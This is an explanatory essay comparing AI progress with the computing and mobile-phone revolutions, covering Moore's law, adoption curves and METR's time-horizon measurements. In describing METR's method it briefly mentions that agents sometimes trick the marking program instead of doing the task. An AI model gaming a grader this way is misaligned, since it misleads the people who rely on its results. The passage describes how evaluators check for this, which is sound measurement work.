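# The pace of AI progress compared with the computing and mobile-phone revolutions

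## What is being compared, and what would make AI different in kind?

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it to the computer and the mobile phone. Both improved steadily for decades, mainly because engineers kept fitting more transistors, the tiny switches that carry out computation, onto each chip. The number doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. Both also took decades to spread from laboratories and large companies to most of the public, and businesses needed years more to reorganise their work around them. Governments, firms and workers will have a generation to adapt if AI follows the same timetable, but may have only a few years if it is a different sort of technology.

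Economists call the computer a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Electricity is the other standard example. Few people on either side of the dispute would object to calling AI a general-purpose technology, but the two sides disagree about whether it will behave like the earlier ones.

An AI model here means a large neural network, which is a mathematical function with a vast number of values that a developer adjusts using data. The best-known kind is the large language model. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text, then train it further on human judgements and on problems with known answers. A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, lets users converse with a model. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. It receives a goal, takes a step such as searching the web or running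 a program, reads the result, and picks the next step, sometimes for hours. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that by January 2026 some of the strongest engineers he had ever met were handing over almost all their coding to AI. He sees the technology up close but also has a commercial interest in it.

### Who draws the comparison

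Industry figures were comparing AI with the mobile phone within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In February 2023 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, told an audience at Berkeley's Haas School of Business that ChatGPT had created an "iPhone moment" for AI. According to ETCentric's *Nvidia Chief Suggests ChatGPT Marks an AI Inflection Point* (2023), he meant that it had caught the imagination of millions of people, who used it for everything from writing code to planning meals. Huang repeated the phrase at his company's conference on 21 March, and NVIDIA's *GTC Keynote Wrap-Up* mentioned it alongside ChatGPT's more than 100 million users. In a blog post the same week, Bill Gates, a founder of Microsoft, ranked AI with the microprocessor, the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone. BigDATAwire (2023) covered both men's remarks. Huang was talking about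 popularity and Gates about eventual importance, so neither comparison implies anything about how fast AI would improve.

In *AI eats the world* (2026), the technology analyst Benedict Evans says that a new platform reshapes the technology industry every 10 to 15 years: mainframes, then PCs, the web, smartphones, and now generative AI. He considers AI "as big a deal as the Internet or mobile", but no bigger, in an interview summarised by Podcast Digest's *The most rational take on AI you’ll hear this year*. But a slide in the 2025 edition of *AI Eats the World* describes one difference. People knew the physical limits of what could happen the following year with PCs, the web and smartphones, but they don't know those limits for large language models. If Evans doesn't know how much better the technology can get, he needs some other reason, perhaps the slowness of customers, to say that its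 effects will be no bigger than the internet's.

In April 2024, Amar Bhidé, a professor of health policy at Columbia University, made a more thorough case for gradual change. His *The New Emperor's Old Clothes* groups AI with steam engines, telephony, computers and vaccines, which many people improved piecemeal by finding and solving problems nobody had anticipated. He pointed out that IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion 40 years after an IBM researcher wrote a first chess program, and that IBM's Watson won a television quiz in 2011 and then failed commercially. He also expected limits, because machine learning needs reliable feedback. Such feedback requires unambiguous outcomes from a stable process, which human intentions and creativity do not supply.

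Parts of this have aged badly. Bhidé judged language models largely by chatbots that had failed to help him with a book. His worry about buggy AI-written software is also no longer a reason to think programmers would not use AI, because they now use coding agents. The point about feedback has held up better, since AI has advanced furthest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

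The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, made a related case in September 2025 in *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*. The paper traces neural networks to the 1940s and machine learning to the 1950s, and treats AI as the latest stage of a digital technology that began with binary logic in the 1930s. It argues that AI would find it hard even to match the internet's effect on society between 1995 and 2020. But this long history is weaker evidence about pace than ITIF supposes, because old ideas can produce rapid change once the missing ingredients arrive. By ITIF's own account, useful AI systems appeared only recently because that was when enough training data, processing power and cheap cloud computing became available.

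Leaders of AI companies expect much faster change. In October 2024 Amodei predicted that AI would speed up biology and medicine roughly tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. That period begins only once "powerful AI" exists, by which he means systems more able than Nobel laureates across most fields. He was open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. In February 2025, in *Three Observations*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, placed human-level AI in a line of tools running through electricity, the transistor, the computer and the internet, but added that it was hard not to say "this time it's different".

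### Four things to measure

Much of this disagreement is less direct than it looks, because the speakers are measuring different things. Four need separate treatment.

- **Capability** is what a system can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it for that purpose. For computers the nearest equivalents are calculations per second or transistors per chip.
- **Price** is what a user pays for a fixed level of capability.
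- **Uptake**, or diffusion, is the spread of the technology into regular use by people and organisations.
- **Economic effect** is the change in output, productivity, wages and jobs that follows.

Amodei's claims concern AI's capability, Huang's iPhone moment concerns uptake, and the ITIF test concerns effects on society, so all three could be right. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who writes about AI models, gives a recent example of how much these measures can differ. He accepts that the technical change is comparable to the industrial revolution. Yet he could easily have spent several weeks away from work that summer without thinking about AI, because most people have no tangible new goods from it. One person's holiday is weak evidence about an economy, but it shows why rapid gains in capability cannot substitute for the other three measures.

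### Five meanings of "different in kind"

The claim that AI differs in kind from computers and phones can mean at least five things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Meaning | Observation that would count for it | What could pass for it |
|---|---|---|
| A faster rate with the same shape | A shorter doubling time than computers had, which then stays constant | Setting AI's fastest-moving measure against a slow one for computers |
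| A rate that itself rises | Each doubling takes less time than the one before | A change of tests, or a single burst of spending |
| A sudden jump | One system lands far above the earlier trend, by many years' worth of progress | A popular product that reveals abilities which already existed |
| A technology that improves itself | With the same researchers and computing power, better AI yields faster AI progress, and the effect grows with each generation | AI helping with research without raising the pace |
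| A replacement for human thought in general | AI takes over work across unrelated occupations, including the new jobs people would have moved to | AI does most of each job while people keep an essential part |

The first two can be described with one formula. If a quantity grows exponentially, its size after time *t* is its starting size times 2^(*t*/*d*), where *d* is the doubling time. On a logarithmic chart, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, this growth appears as a straight line. A smaller *d* makes the line steeper. If *d* keeps shrinking, the line curves upward.

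Altman's figures for price illustrate the first meaning. He put the fall in the cost of a given level of AI at about tenfold every 12 months, compared with a Moore's law of twofold every 18 months. (The 18-month version is common in the industry, but transistor counts doubled closer to every two years.) A tenfold fall in a year means that the price halves about every 3.6 months, so one year's fall matches five years of Moore's law at the 18-month rate. If AI's rate holds steady, it would still be doing what computers did, but much faster.

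Time horizons are the relevant measure of whether the rate of progress is rising. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need for the task. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) cites figures from the research organisation METR showing that the time horizon on certain software tasks has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every three to four months since 2024. Capability has therefore accelerated, but it is harder to say whether the acceleration is continuing, because a single shift from one steady rate to a faster one would produce the same two figures.

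The two camps disagree less about sudden jumps than their tone suggests. Bhidé denied that language models were discontinuities, and Amodei describes a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's cognitive abilities even as the public swings between excitement and disappointment. Someone can therefore believe that AI will remake the world within a decade without believing that its progress has ever suddenly departed from its trend.

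Recursive self-improvement is the idea that AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. This requires more than AI taking part in AI research, since computers have long helped to make better computers. At the conference where Huang spoke of an iPhone moment, for example, Nvidia also announced software that would let chip-makers use its processors to help produce the next generation of chips.

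Amodei's argument that earlier technologies are a poor guide to jobs depends mostly on the fifth meaning. He compares AI with farm machinery. When machines did 90% of a farm job, people could do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, and their productivity rose. When machines did nearly everything, farm workers moved to factories and later to offices. They could move because each machine covered only a small part of the range of human abilities. Amodei expects AI to cover most or all human cognitive abilities, so that it would also be good at the new jobs, and he calls it a "general labor substitute for humans". He adds that the gaps that used to leave people something to do now close quickly, because a developer can collect examples of whatever a model does badly and train the next model on them. His example is image generators that drew hands with the wrong number of fingers.

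ITIF replies that nearly every complex field, from medicine and law to software and science, still needs human oversight. That was a fair description in 2025, but some human work could remain whether or not AI differs in kind from earlier technologies. Telling the two cases apart requires tracking how the human share of each job changes over time. AI resembles the threshing machine if people keep a stable and valuable share, but not if that share keeps shrinking in many occupations at once, including ones that did not exist before AI.

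None of these meanings implies the others. For example, AI could slowly come to replace human thought in general, and a narrow tool could improve very quickly.

### Ten years of computing overnight

Matt Webb, a British designer and writer, used Moore's law to compare progress in AI with progress in computers. In a blog post of 11 November 2024, which the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted, Webb reported that generative AI had cut a piece of his development work from four days to 20 minutes. He equated this with getting about ten years of Moore's law overnight.

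The arithmetic works if a day means eight working hours. Four such days are 1,920 minutes, which is 96 times as long as 20 minutes. A 96-fold increase takes about 6.6 doublings, or 9.9 years at 18 months each. At the two-year doubling time of transistor counts, it would take 13 years.

The calculation compares unlike things, since Moore's law describes chips and Webb's factor describes how long a person needed to finish a job. A chip 96 times as dense would not have finished that job in 20 minutes, because a programmer spends most of those four days thinking and typing rather than waiting for the machine. To measure a jump, the factor should be compared with how fast programming was speeding up before generative AI. The factor also comes from a single task, reported by someone who had reason to write about it because the result was striking. It therefore doesn't show the average saving or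 whether next year would bring another such factor, whereas chip density doubled repeatedly under Moore's law.

The overall gain also depends on the work that AI does not speed up. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei himself cited Amdahl's law, a computer science principle that the slowest part of a system limits the speed of the whole. Suppose the step AI accelerates 96-fold takes up half of a project's time, and the other half is meetings, decisions and testing that go no faster. The project then takes about 50.5% of its former time, so it runs just under twice as fast. On Webb's scale, that is worth 18 months of Moore's law instead of ten years. Even if the accelerated step took up 90% of the time, the project would run about nine times as fast, which is worth a little under five years.

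Webb's illustration shows another gap, between what a technology can do and how much people use it. He asked readers to imagine the iPhone arriving in 1997 instead of 2007, and said we would not have known what to do with it. Its owners would have had to wait for fast mobile networks and for an industry to write software for it.

### Direction, speed and scale

In November 2026, Dan Williams, who writes the newsletter *Conspicuous Cognition*, set out a position that tends to be overlooked in the debate over whether AI is "just another technology" or "nothing like it". He divides the strong view of AI, which he calls the superintelligence perspective, into three predictions. The first is that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human at virtually every cognitive task. The third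 is that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive, perhaps with a century of technological progress in a decade. He observes that each prediction combines a claim about direction with a claim about speed and scale, and a person can accept the direction while doubting the speed and scale.

Williams takes the direction of AI progress seriously because of what AI has already done. In 2026 it found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, and a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He also considers who forecast such advances. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with proven records gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did so in July of that year. His doubts start from how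 unlikely it is, before considering the specific evidence, that the largest and fastest transformation in history will take place in the next few years. He expects AI to improve itself more slowly than the strong view holds, its abilities to stay more uneven, and its effects to come more gradually. He concedes that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive. Good results on mathematics tests are evidence of AI's capability, but they don't show when its economic effects will come.

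This sets Williams apart from Bhidé, who in 2024 doubted that language models were heading anywhere remarkable without a further breakthrough, and puts him closer to the company leaders than one might expect. Amodei grants that adoption will take years in some places, though he thinks the delay will "merely buy us time", and Altman wrote that the world "will not change all at once". People who agree on the direction still disagree widely about the dates. Lambert thinks the revolution now under way could take a century, while Amodei expects a century's worth of progress in biology within ten years of powerful AI, which he said in January 2026 might be only one or two years off.

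## How fast did computers and mobile phones improve and spread?

Computing got cheaper very quickly for decades, but the rate varied a good deal from one decade to the next, and keeping it up took more and more researchers. People who expect AI to follow computers or phones usually have steadier improvement in mind. Phones relied on the same chips as computers, and also on radio networks, batteries and governments willing to license the airwaves.

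### What Moore predicted

In 1965 Gordon Moore ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, which are chips that hold many transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. His magazine article, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), is mostly about cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads the price of the silicon and packaging over more of them, but it also makes the chip more likely to contain a defect that ruins it. Beyond some point, each extra component therefore raises the average cost per component. The number of components that minimized this average was about 50 in 1965. It had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore saw no reason for this to change for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975.

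Moore based his forecast on only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, reported that the complexity of the most advanced chips had doubled about every year, as he had forecast.

Moore then worked out where the growth had come from. Between 1959 and 1975, the number of components per chip had risen about 65,000-fold. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines let engineers fit about 32 times as many components into the same area, which together explain a 640-fold increase. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverer circuits and devices, which wasted less of the surface on wiring and gaps between components.

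Little room remained for cleverer design, because components already covered most of the chip's surface. Moore thought it could add at most another factor of four. The other two sources had produced 640-fold growth in 16 years, which is 9.3 doublings, or one every 1.7 years. He expected a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade, the version of Moore's law most people now know. He forecast this slowdown by estimating how much further each source of growth could go, which is a better method than extending the trend line.

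### Two centuries of cheaper calculation

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2007) measured the cost of calculations rather than transistors, because calculations are what users buy. From clerks with pencils in 1850 to the computers of 2006, the price of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion after inflation. Nordhaus measured speed relative to a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. He compared early machines by how fast they added, and recent ones by how fast they ran standard test programs.

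Nearly all of this happened after 1944. Before then, mechanical calculators improved by around 3% a year, probably no faster than productivity in the whole economy. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends the record to 2022 for central processing units (CPUs), the main general-purpose chips in most computers. The figures below convert both studies' logarithmic rates to ordinary percentages.

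| Period | What the figures cover | Yearly fall in cost | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | Whole computers (Nordhaus) | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | Whole computers (Nordhaus) | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | Whole computers (Nordhaus) | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | Whole computers (Nordhaus) | 19% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | Whole computers (Nordhaus) | 52% | 0.9 years |
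| 1995–2006 | Whole computers (Nordhaus) | 46% | 1.1 years |
| 2000–2005 | CPUs only (Coyle and Hampton) | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 2005–2015 | CPUs only (Coyle and Hampton) | 19% | 3.4 years |
| 2015–2022 | CPUs only (Coyle and Hampton) | 3% | 21 years |

The cost of computing halved about every 11 months in the decade of fastest decline, but took more than three years to halve in the decade before. Nordhaus could not explain the earlier slowdown. He also found two clear accelerations, in the mid-1940s and the mid-1980s, the first of which came with electronic machines about 20 years before Moore's article. An acceleration in AI would therefore not by itself make AI unlike computers, although computing sped up twice in sixty years and slowed down in between.

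The last row of the table averages four tests that disagree. On tests of how many tasks a chip completes in a given time, Coyle and Hampton found that costs were still falling by 9% to 11% a year after 2015. On one test of how quickly a chip finishes a single task, costs rose. They suggest that demand for scientific and AI computing may have pushed up the price of suitable chips, and that shortages during the pandemic may have raised it further. All four tests mainly reflect powerful servers rather than home computers.

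Transistor counts are a poor guide to computer performance. Nordhaus estimates that between 1982 and 2001, performance grew 18 percentage points a year faster than Moore's law implied. Since 2000, CPU performance has grown more slowly than Moore's law.

### Why processors stopped getting faster

In 1965, Moore thought that a chip with tens of thousands of components would not overheat, because smaller components would run faster on the same power. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, later worked out the details, and engineers call the result Dennard scaling.

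Suppose a new generation of chips makes each transistor 30% shorter and 30% narrower. Each transistor's area falls to 0.7 × 0.7, or about half, so twice as many fit on the chip. Each one also switches in 30% less time, so the chip can run about 40% faster. If engineers lower the voltage by 30% too, each transistor uses half the power. The chip then has twice as many transistors and runs faster, but it uses the same power as before and gets no hotter.

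The voltage could not keep falling, because lowering the threshold at which a transistor switches on exponentially increases the current that leaks through it when it is off. *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* dates the end of Dennard scaling to the 90-nanometre generation of chips, in the mid-2000s. Transistors kept shrinking, but packing more of them onto a chip now produced more heat.

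From 2004 manufacturers responded by putting several processors, or cores, on each chip instead of making one core faster. As Amdahl's law describes, this speeds up only the work that a program can split into parts and run at the same time. *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* projected how much faster a chip of fixed size and power could become by adding cores between 2008 and 2018. For programs that split up well, it projected a chip 7.9 times as fast on optimistic assumptions and 3.7 times as fast on more realistic ones, compared with 32 times if speed had doubled five times.

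By then transistor counts were also falling behind Moore's law. By 2018 Intel's processors had roughly a fifteenth of the transistors it predicted. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has since announced even smaller gains. TSMC (2025) says its A14 process, due in 2028, will fit just over 20% more logic into a given area than its N2 process of 2025. At that pace density takes about 11 years to double. TSMC (2026) says a further version, due in 2029, will save another 6% of area. In July 2026 the company's head, C.C. Wei, said that developing a new process and bringing it to full production now takes five to seven years, according to TrendForce (2026).

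The cost and energy advantages of shrinking transistors have also "nearly stopped", according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026). Hutcheson (2025) has championed Moore's law for over 40 years, but in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* he considers it dead because the cost of each unit of silicon area is rising faster than density. Moore's original argument was about the cheapest way to make a component, so this is a more serious failure than a late doubling would be.

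Yet some computing is still getting cheaper quickly. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once, were built for video games and now run most AI. Coyle and Hampton found that the cost of GPU computing fell by 28% a year from 2006 to 2015 and by 17% a year from 2015 to 2022. They estimate that the cost of computing as a whole fell after 2015 by about 4% a year if few users switched to GPUs, or by about 17% a year if half of all computing did. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the performance of AI chips per dollar grew by about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, doubling every 1.7 years.

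Better design probably explains much of why AI chips are improving this fast even though transistors have almost stopped getting cheaper. A chip that only has to do the arithmetic of neural networks can devote more of its transistors to that arithmetic. Manufacturers are also joining more silicon together. TSMC now sells packages with 5.5 times the area that its machines can print in one exposure, and plans packages with 14 times that area for 2028. Moore's 1975 list also included bigger chips and cleverer design, and he warned that gains from cleverer design run out.

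### S-curves inside a long exponential

New products tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again as fewer people are left to buy them. On a chart this makes an S-curve. The usual formula is

share of users = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))

where *K* is the ceiling, *m* is the year in which the share reaches half the ceiling, and *r* sets the speed. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/*r* years.

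In the United States, for example, the Census Bureau found a home computer in 8.2% of households in 1984 and in 51% in 2000. This example assumes that every household will eventually have one, so *K* is 100%. The ratio of households with a computer to those without rose from 0.089 to 1.04 over those 16 years. Under the formula, this ratio grows by a factor of e^*r* each year, so *r* is the natural logarithm of 1.04/0.089, divided by 16, or about 0.153. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% of households should take about 29 years. The same curve gives 62% for 2003, and the Bureau's survey that year found 61.8%.

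Nobody can tell from early adoption figures where adoption will level off. While the share of households that have adopted a technology is small, an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, and a curve that levels off at 40% of households would have fitted the figures available in 1984 equally well.

Technical performance often follows S-curves as well, and a series of them can look like one long exponential curve. In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) studied the number of transistors per square millimetre on the densest Fairchild and Intel chips from 1959 to 2013. They found six waves of growth, in each of which density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for at least three. They link several waves to new manufacturing methods, such as printing circuits with deep-ultraviolet lasers, which Intel used to make every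 processor it released from 1998 onwards.

Together, the waves come close to Moore's law. Each wave raised density tenfold, or 3.3 doublings, and lasted nine years on average, so density doubled about every 33 months overall. Fitting a plain exponential to the data from 1973 onwards gives the same doubling time.

Adding curves always improves the fit, so Burg and Ausubel used a statistical test that penalises extra curves, and six still did better than one or two. But their method began by searching for steep stretches followed by flat ones, so it was likely to find some, and the data come from only two companies. The flat stretches matter more than the number of curves, because someone watching chip density during one of them would have had three years of evidence that progress had ended, even though it later resumed.

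### The effort behind the trend

A new wave starts only if somebody invents the next method, and that has become much harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, as they assume, a team the size of the early 1970s workforce would now need around 36 years for a doubling that the modern workforce achieves in two.

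Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an earlier version of the paper, objects to the word "harder". Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, and it argues that going from 32 million to 64 million is a far bigger step than going from one to two, so it should be no surprise that it takes more people. This is a fair point about what counts as a constant amount of progress, but it doesn't change a forecast, because both descriptions imply that the exponential would have flattened if the industry had stopped adding researchers.

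Calling this progress "steady" is misleading, because research effort had to double roughly once a decade to keep chip density growing at the same rate. The industry could pay for this because falling chip prices kept bringing in new buyers. Forecasters can't tell from a straight line on a chart of past progress whether the effort behind it will keep growing.

### How phones spread

Mobile phones started slowly compared with their later growth. In 1947, engineers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, described the cellular network, which divides a region into small cells, each with its own radio mast, so that callers in different cells can use the same frequency. The first commercial network opened in Tokyo in 1979, and the United States got its first in Chicago in 1983. Engineers had needed better electronics to transfer calls between masts as callers moved,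 and American regulators did not license the service until the early 1980s.

Operators have since replaced their networks about once a decade.

| Generation | First commercial network | Headline data rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1G | Japan, 1979 | Designed for voice |
| 2G | Finland, 1991 | 9.6 kilobits per second |
| 3G | Japan, 2001 | 384 kilobits per second |
| 4G | Norway and Sweden, 2009 | 100 megabits per second |
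| 5G | South Korea and the United States, 2019 | 20 gigabits per second |

These are design targets, and users get much less. The headline rate rose about two million-fold between 2G and 5G, equivalent to doubling every 16 months. That is faster than transistor counts grew, but customers got the increase in steps, each of which had to wait for new licences, masts and handsets.

Handsets also became much cheaper. The Motorola DynaTAC, the first hand-held mobile phone on general sale, cost $3,995 in 1983 and had about half an hour of talk time. By 2005 Motorola was supplying basic phones for poor countries at under $40. Before adjusting for inflation, the price had fallen by a factor of about 100 in 22 years, halving about every 3.3 years.

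Prices fall partly because manufacturers learn by making things. In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled, a pattern known as a learning curve, or Wright's law. Going from one million phones to one billion takes ten doublings. If handset prices had fallen at the same rate, they would have dropped to 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107, of their starting level, taking a $3,995 phone to about $430. Actual prices fell further, partly because the chips inside were getting cheaper for reasons unrelated to handset production.

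On a learning curve, prices fall with cumulative production rather than with time. While sales are taking off, cumulative production doubles every year or two, so prices drop quickly and more people buy. Once most people own the product, the next doubling takes many years, and learning brings few further price cuts.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that collects telephone statistics, counted about 11 million mobile subscriptions worldwide in 1990, 740 million in 2000, 5.3 billion in 2010 and 8.3 billion in 2020. Subscriptions doubled about every 20 months in the 1990s, far more growth than forecasters in the 1980s had predicted. The doubling time rose to three and a half years in the 2000s and about 15 years in the 2010s, so growth followed a clear S-curve. The totals overstate the number of users because many people have more than one subscription.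 The ITU estimates that about four in five people aged ten or over owned a mobile phone in 2024.

Cheap handsets were one reason mobile phones spread. Another was that European countries agreed on a single digital standard, GSM, so one handset worked across borders and manufacturers could sell the same model everywhere. Many governments also licensed competitors to the state telephone company. Prepaid cards let people without a bank account or credit record buy a few minutes at a time. In much of Africa and South Asia, mobile networks reached villages that had never had a telephone line.

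Smartphones combined even more technologies. Apple's first iPhone, released in 2007, had a touchscreen, a lithium-ion battery, a camera and a computer chip, all of which already existed. It ran on a 2G data network. The iPhone became a platform for other companies' software only in 2008, when Apple added 3G and an app store.

### Which technology spread fastest?

How fast computers and mobile phones improved and spread depends on the starting date. Census Bureau surveys show when half of American households had a computer and an internet connection. The best-known phone surveys, by the Pew Research Center, count adults instead. This difference makes phones look a little slower by comparison, since a single computer is enough for a whole household to be counted.

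| Technology | Reached half of the US | Years from an early start | Years from a later start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 2000 (households) | 25, from the Altair kit of 1975 | 19, from the IBM PC of 1981 |
| Internet | 2001 (households) | 32, from the ARPANET research network of 1969 | 10, from the public release of the World Wide Web in 1991 |
| Mobile phone | About 2001 (adults) | 28, from the first hand-held call in 1973 | 18, from the Chicago network of 1983 |
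| Smartphone | About 2012 (adults) | 18, from IBM's Simon of 1994 | 5, from the iPhone of 2007 |

Switching from the early start dates to the later ones moves the internet from slowest of the four technologies to second fastest, and the personal computer from second fastest to slowest. Smartphones spread fastest with either set of dates, but if we count from 1991 for the internet and 1994 for smartphones, the internet spread almost twice as fast as smartphones.

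A technology has no single correct start date. An early date includes years when the technology was too crude or too expensive for most people, while a late one omits the work that made the popular product possible. A fair comparison uses the same kind of event for each technology, such as the first product that ordinary people could buy. This is hard to apply to the internet, which nobody sold as a single product.

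### "Like computers" and "like phones"

Computers and mobile phones both relied on cheap transistors, and both took just under 20 years to go from an early commercial product to reaching half of the American public. In each case, the central invention needed other things to be in place first, such as software for the computer and masts and licences for the phone.

The main obstacles to the spread of mobile phones were price and coverage, since people already knew how to make a telephone call and could use a new phone the same day. A computer, by contrast, was useful only once someone had written a program for the job and, in a business, reorganized the work around it, which is one reason its effect on productivity took so long to appear. Phone ownership levels off when nearly everyone has one, but there is no obvious limit to how much computation people will buy if the price keeps falling.

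If AI develops as computers did, a basic input will therefore get cheaper for decades, at an uneven rate, while organisations slowly find uses for it. Most of the world will have AI within a generation if it spreads like mobile phones, and growth in the number of users will then slow sharply. Smartphones spread faster than computers or earlier mobile phones, partly because billions of people already had a phone contract and replaced their handsets every few years.

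## How fast are AI capabilities improving?

Engineers could follow the progress of computers by counting transistors or timing calculations. AI has no equivalent unit, so researchers test models and look for a trend in the results. Most tests stop being informative within a year or two, once the best models get nearly everything right. Forecasters most often cite the time horizon, a measure that METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced in March 2025. It rates tasks by how long they take people, which partly avoids the problem because testers can keep adding longer tasks.

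### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and, usually, a program that scores the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next steps.

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's "human time" is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average on which one very slow attempt has less influence.
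2. METR runs an AI agent six times on each task and records whether it succeeds. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the marking program instead of doing the work.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the agent's chance of success for any human time. The chance is close to 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which it passes through 80%.

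The curve has the formula

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time. A more able model has a higher *α*, and *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*).

An imaginary model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a *β* of 0.6 would complete about 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be only 24 minutes. Both horizons come from the same curve, which has two adjustable numbers, so the 80% figure is not a separate measurement. METR (2026) pointed out in January that a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the improvement flattens the whole curve.

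A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, and someone who already knows the code would often need less time.

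### From seven months to under four

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model they had tested, could complete tasks that take skilled humans about 50 minutes, with a 50% success rate. The length of tasks that leading models could complete at that rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024.

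METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the method in January 2026, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Changing the tasks altered the recent trend.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

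The top row is a weak test of the revision because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models. In the other rows, the trend became steeper at both ends. The estimates for two 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the trend depends partly on which tasks the testers choose.

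By May 2026 the best models were too good for the revised tasks as well, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues therefore used new, harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update of 20 November 2026. They reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation, but still did worse than people on tasks that call for judgement, such as designing a useful new test.

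A rough check gives a similar pace. Going from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 takes 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. This is only approximate, because the two points come from different sets of tasks. The November doubling time is no shorter than the 89 days that METR found in January for models since 2024. Progress on this measure is much faster than it was before 2024, but these figures don't show that it is still accelerating.

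### Tenfold a year, against 1.4-fold

AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, or 3.3 times a year, so they grow tenfold annually. Under Moore's law, transistor counts doubled every two years, which is 1.4-fold growth a year. Time horizons therefore double as many times in one year as transistor counts did in almost seven.

A doubling in time horizon is not equivalent to a doubling in transistor count. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that a time horizon is a statistical estimate, whereas a transistor count is a physical quantity, and a task that takes people twice as long need not be twice as hard for AI. The paper reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and let the data determine how difficulty rises with the time a task takes people. Between about two and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises. Going from a three-minute horizon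 to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold gain.

Models crossed this easy stretch mostly in 2024, so some of that year's rapid growth may be due more to the tasks than to improvements in the models. But the pace held up after models had passed that stretch. On METR's revised tasks, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 3.7 months.

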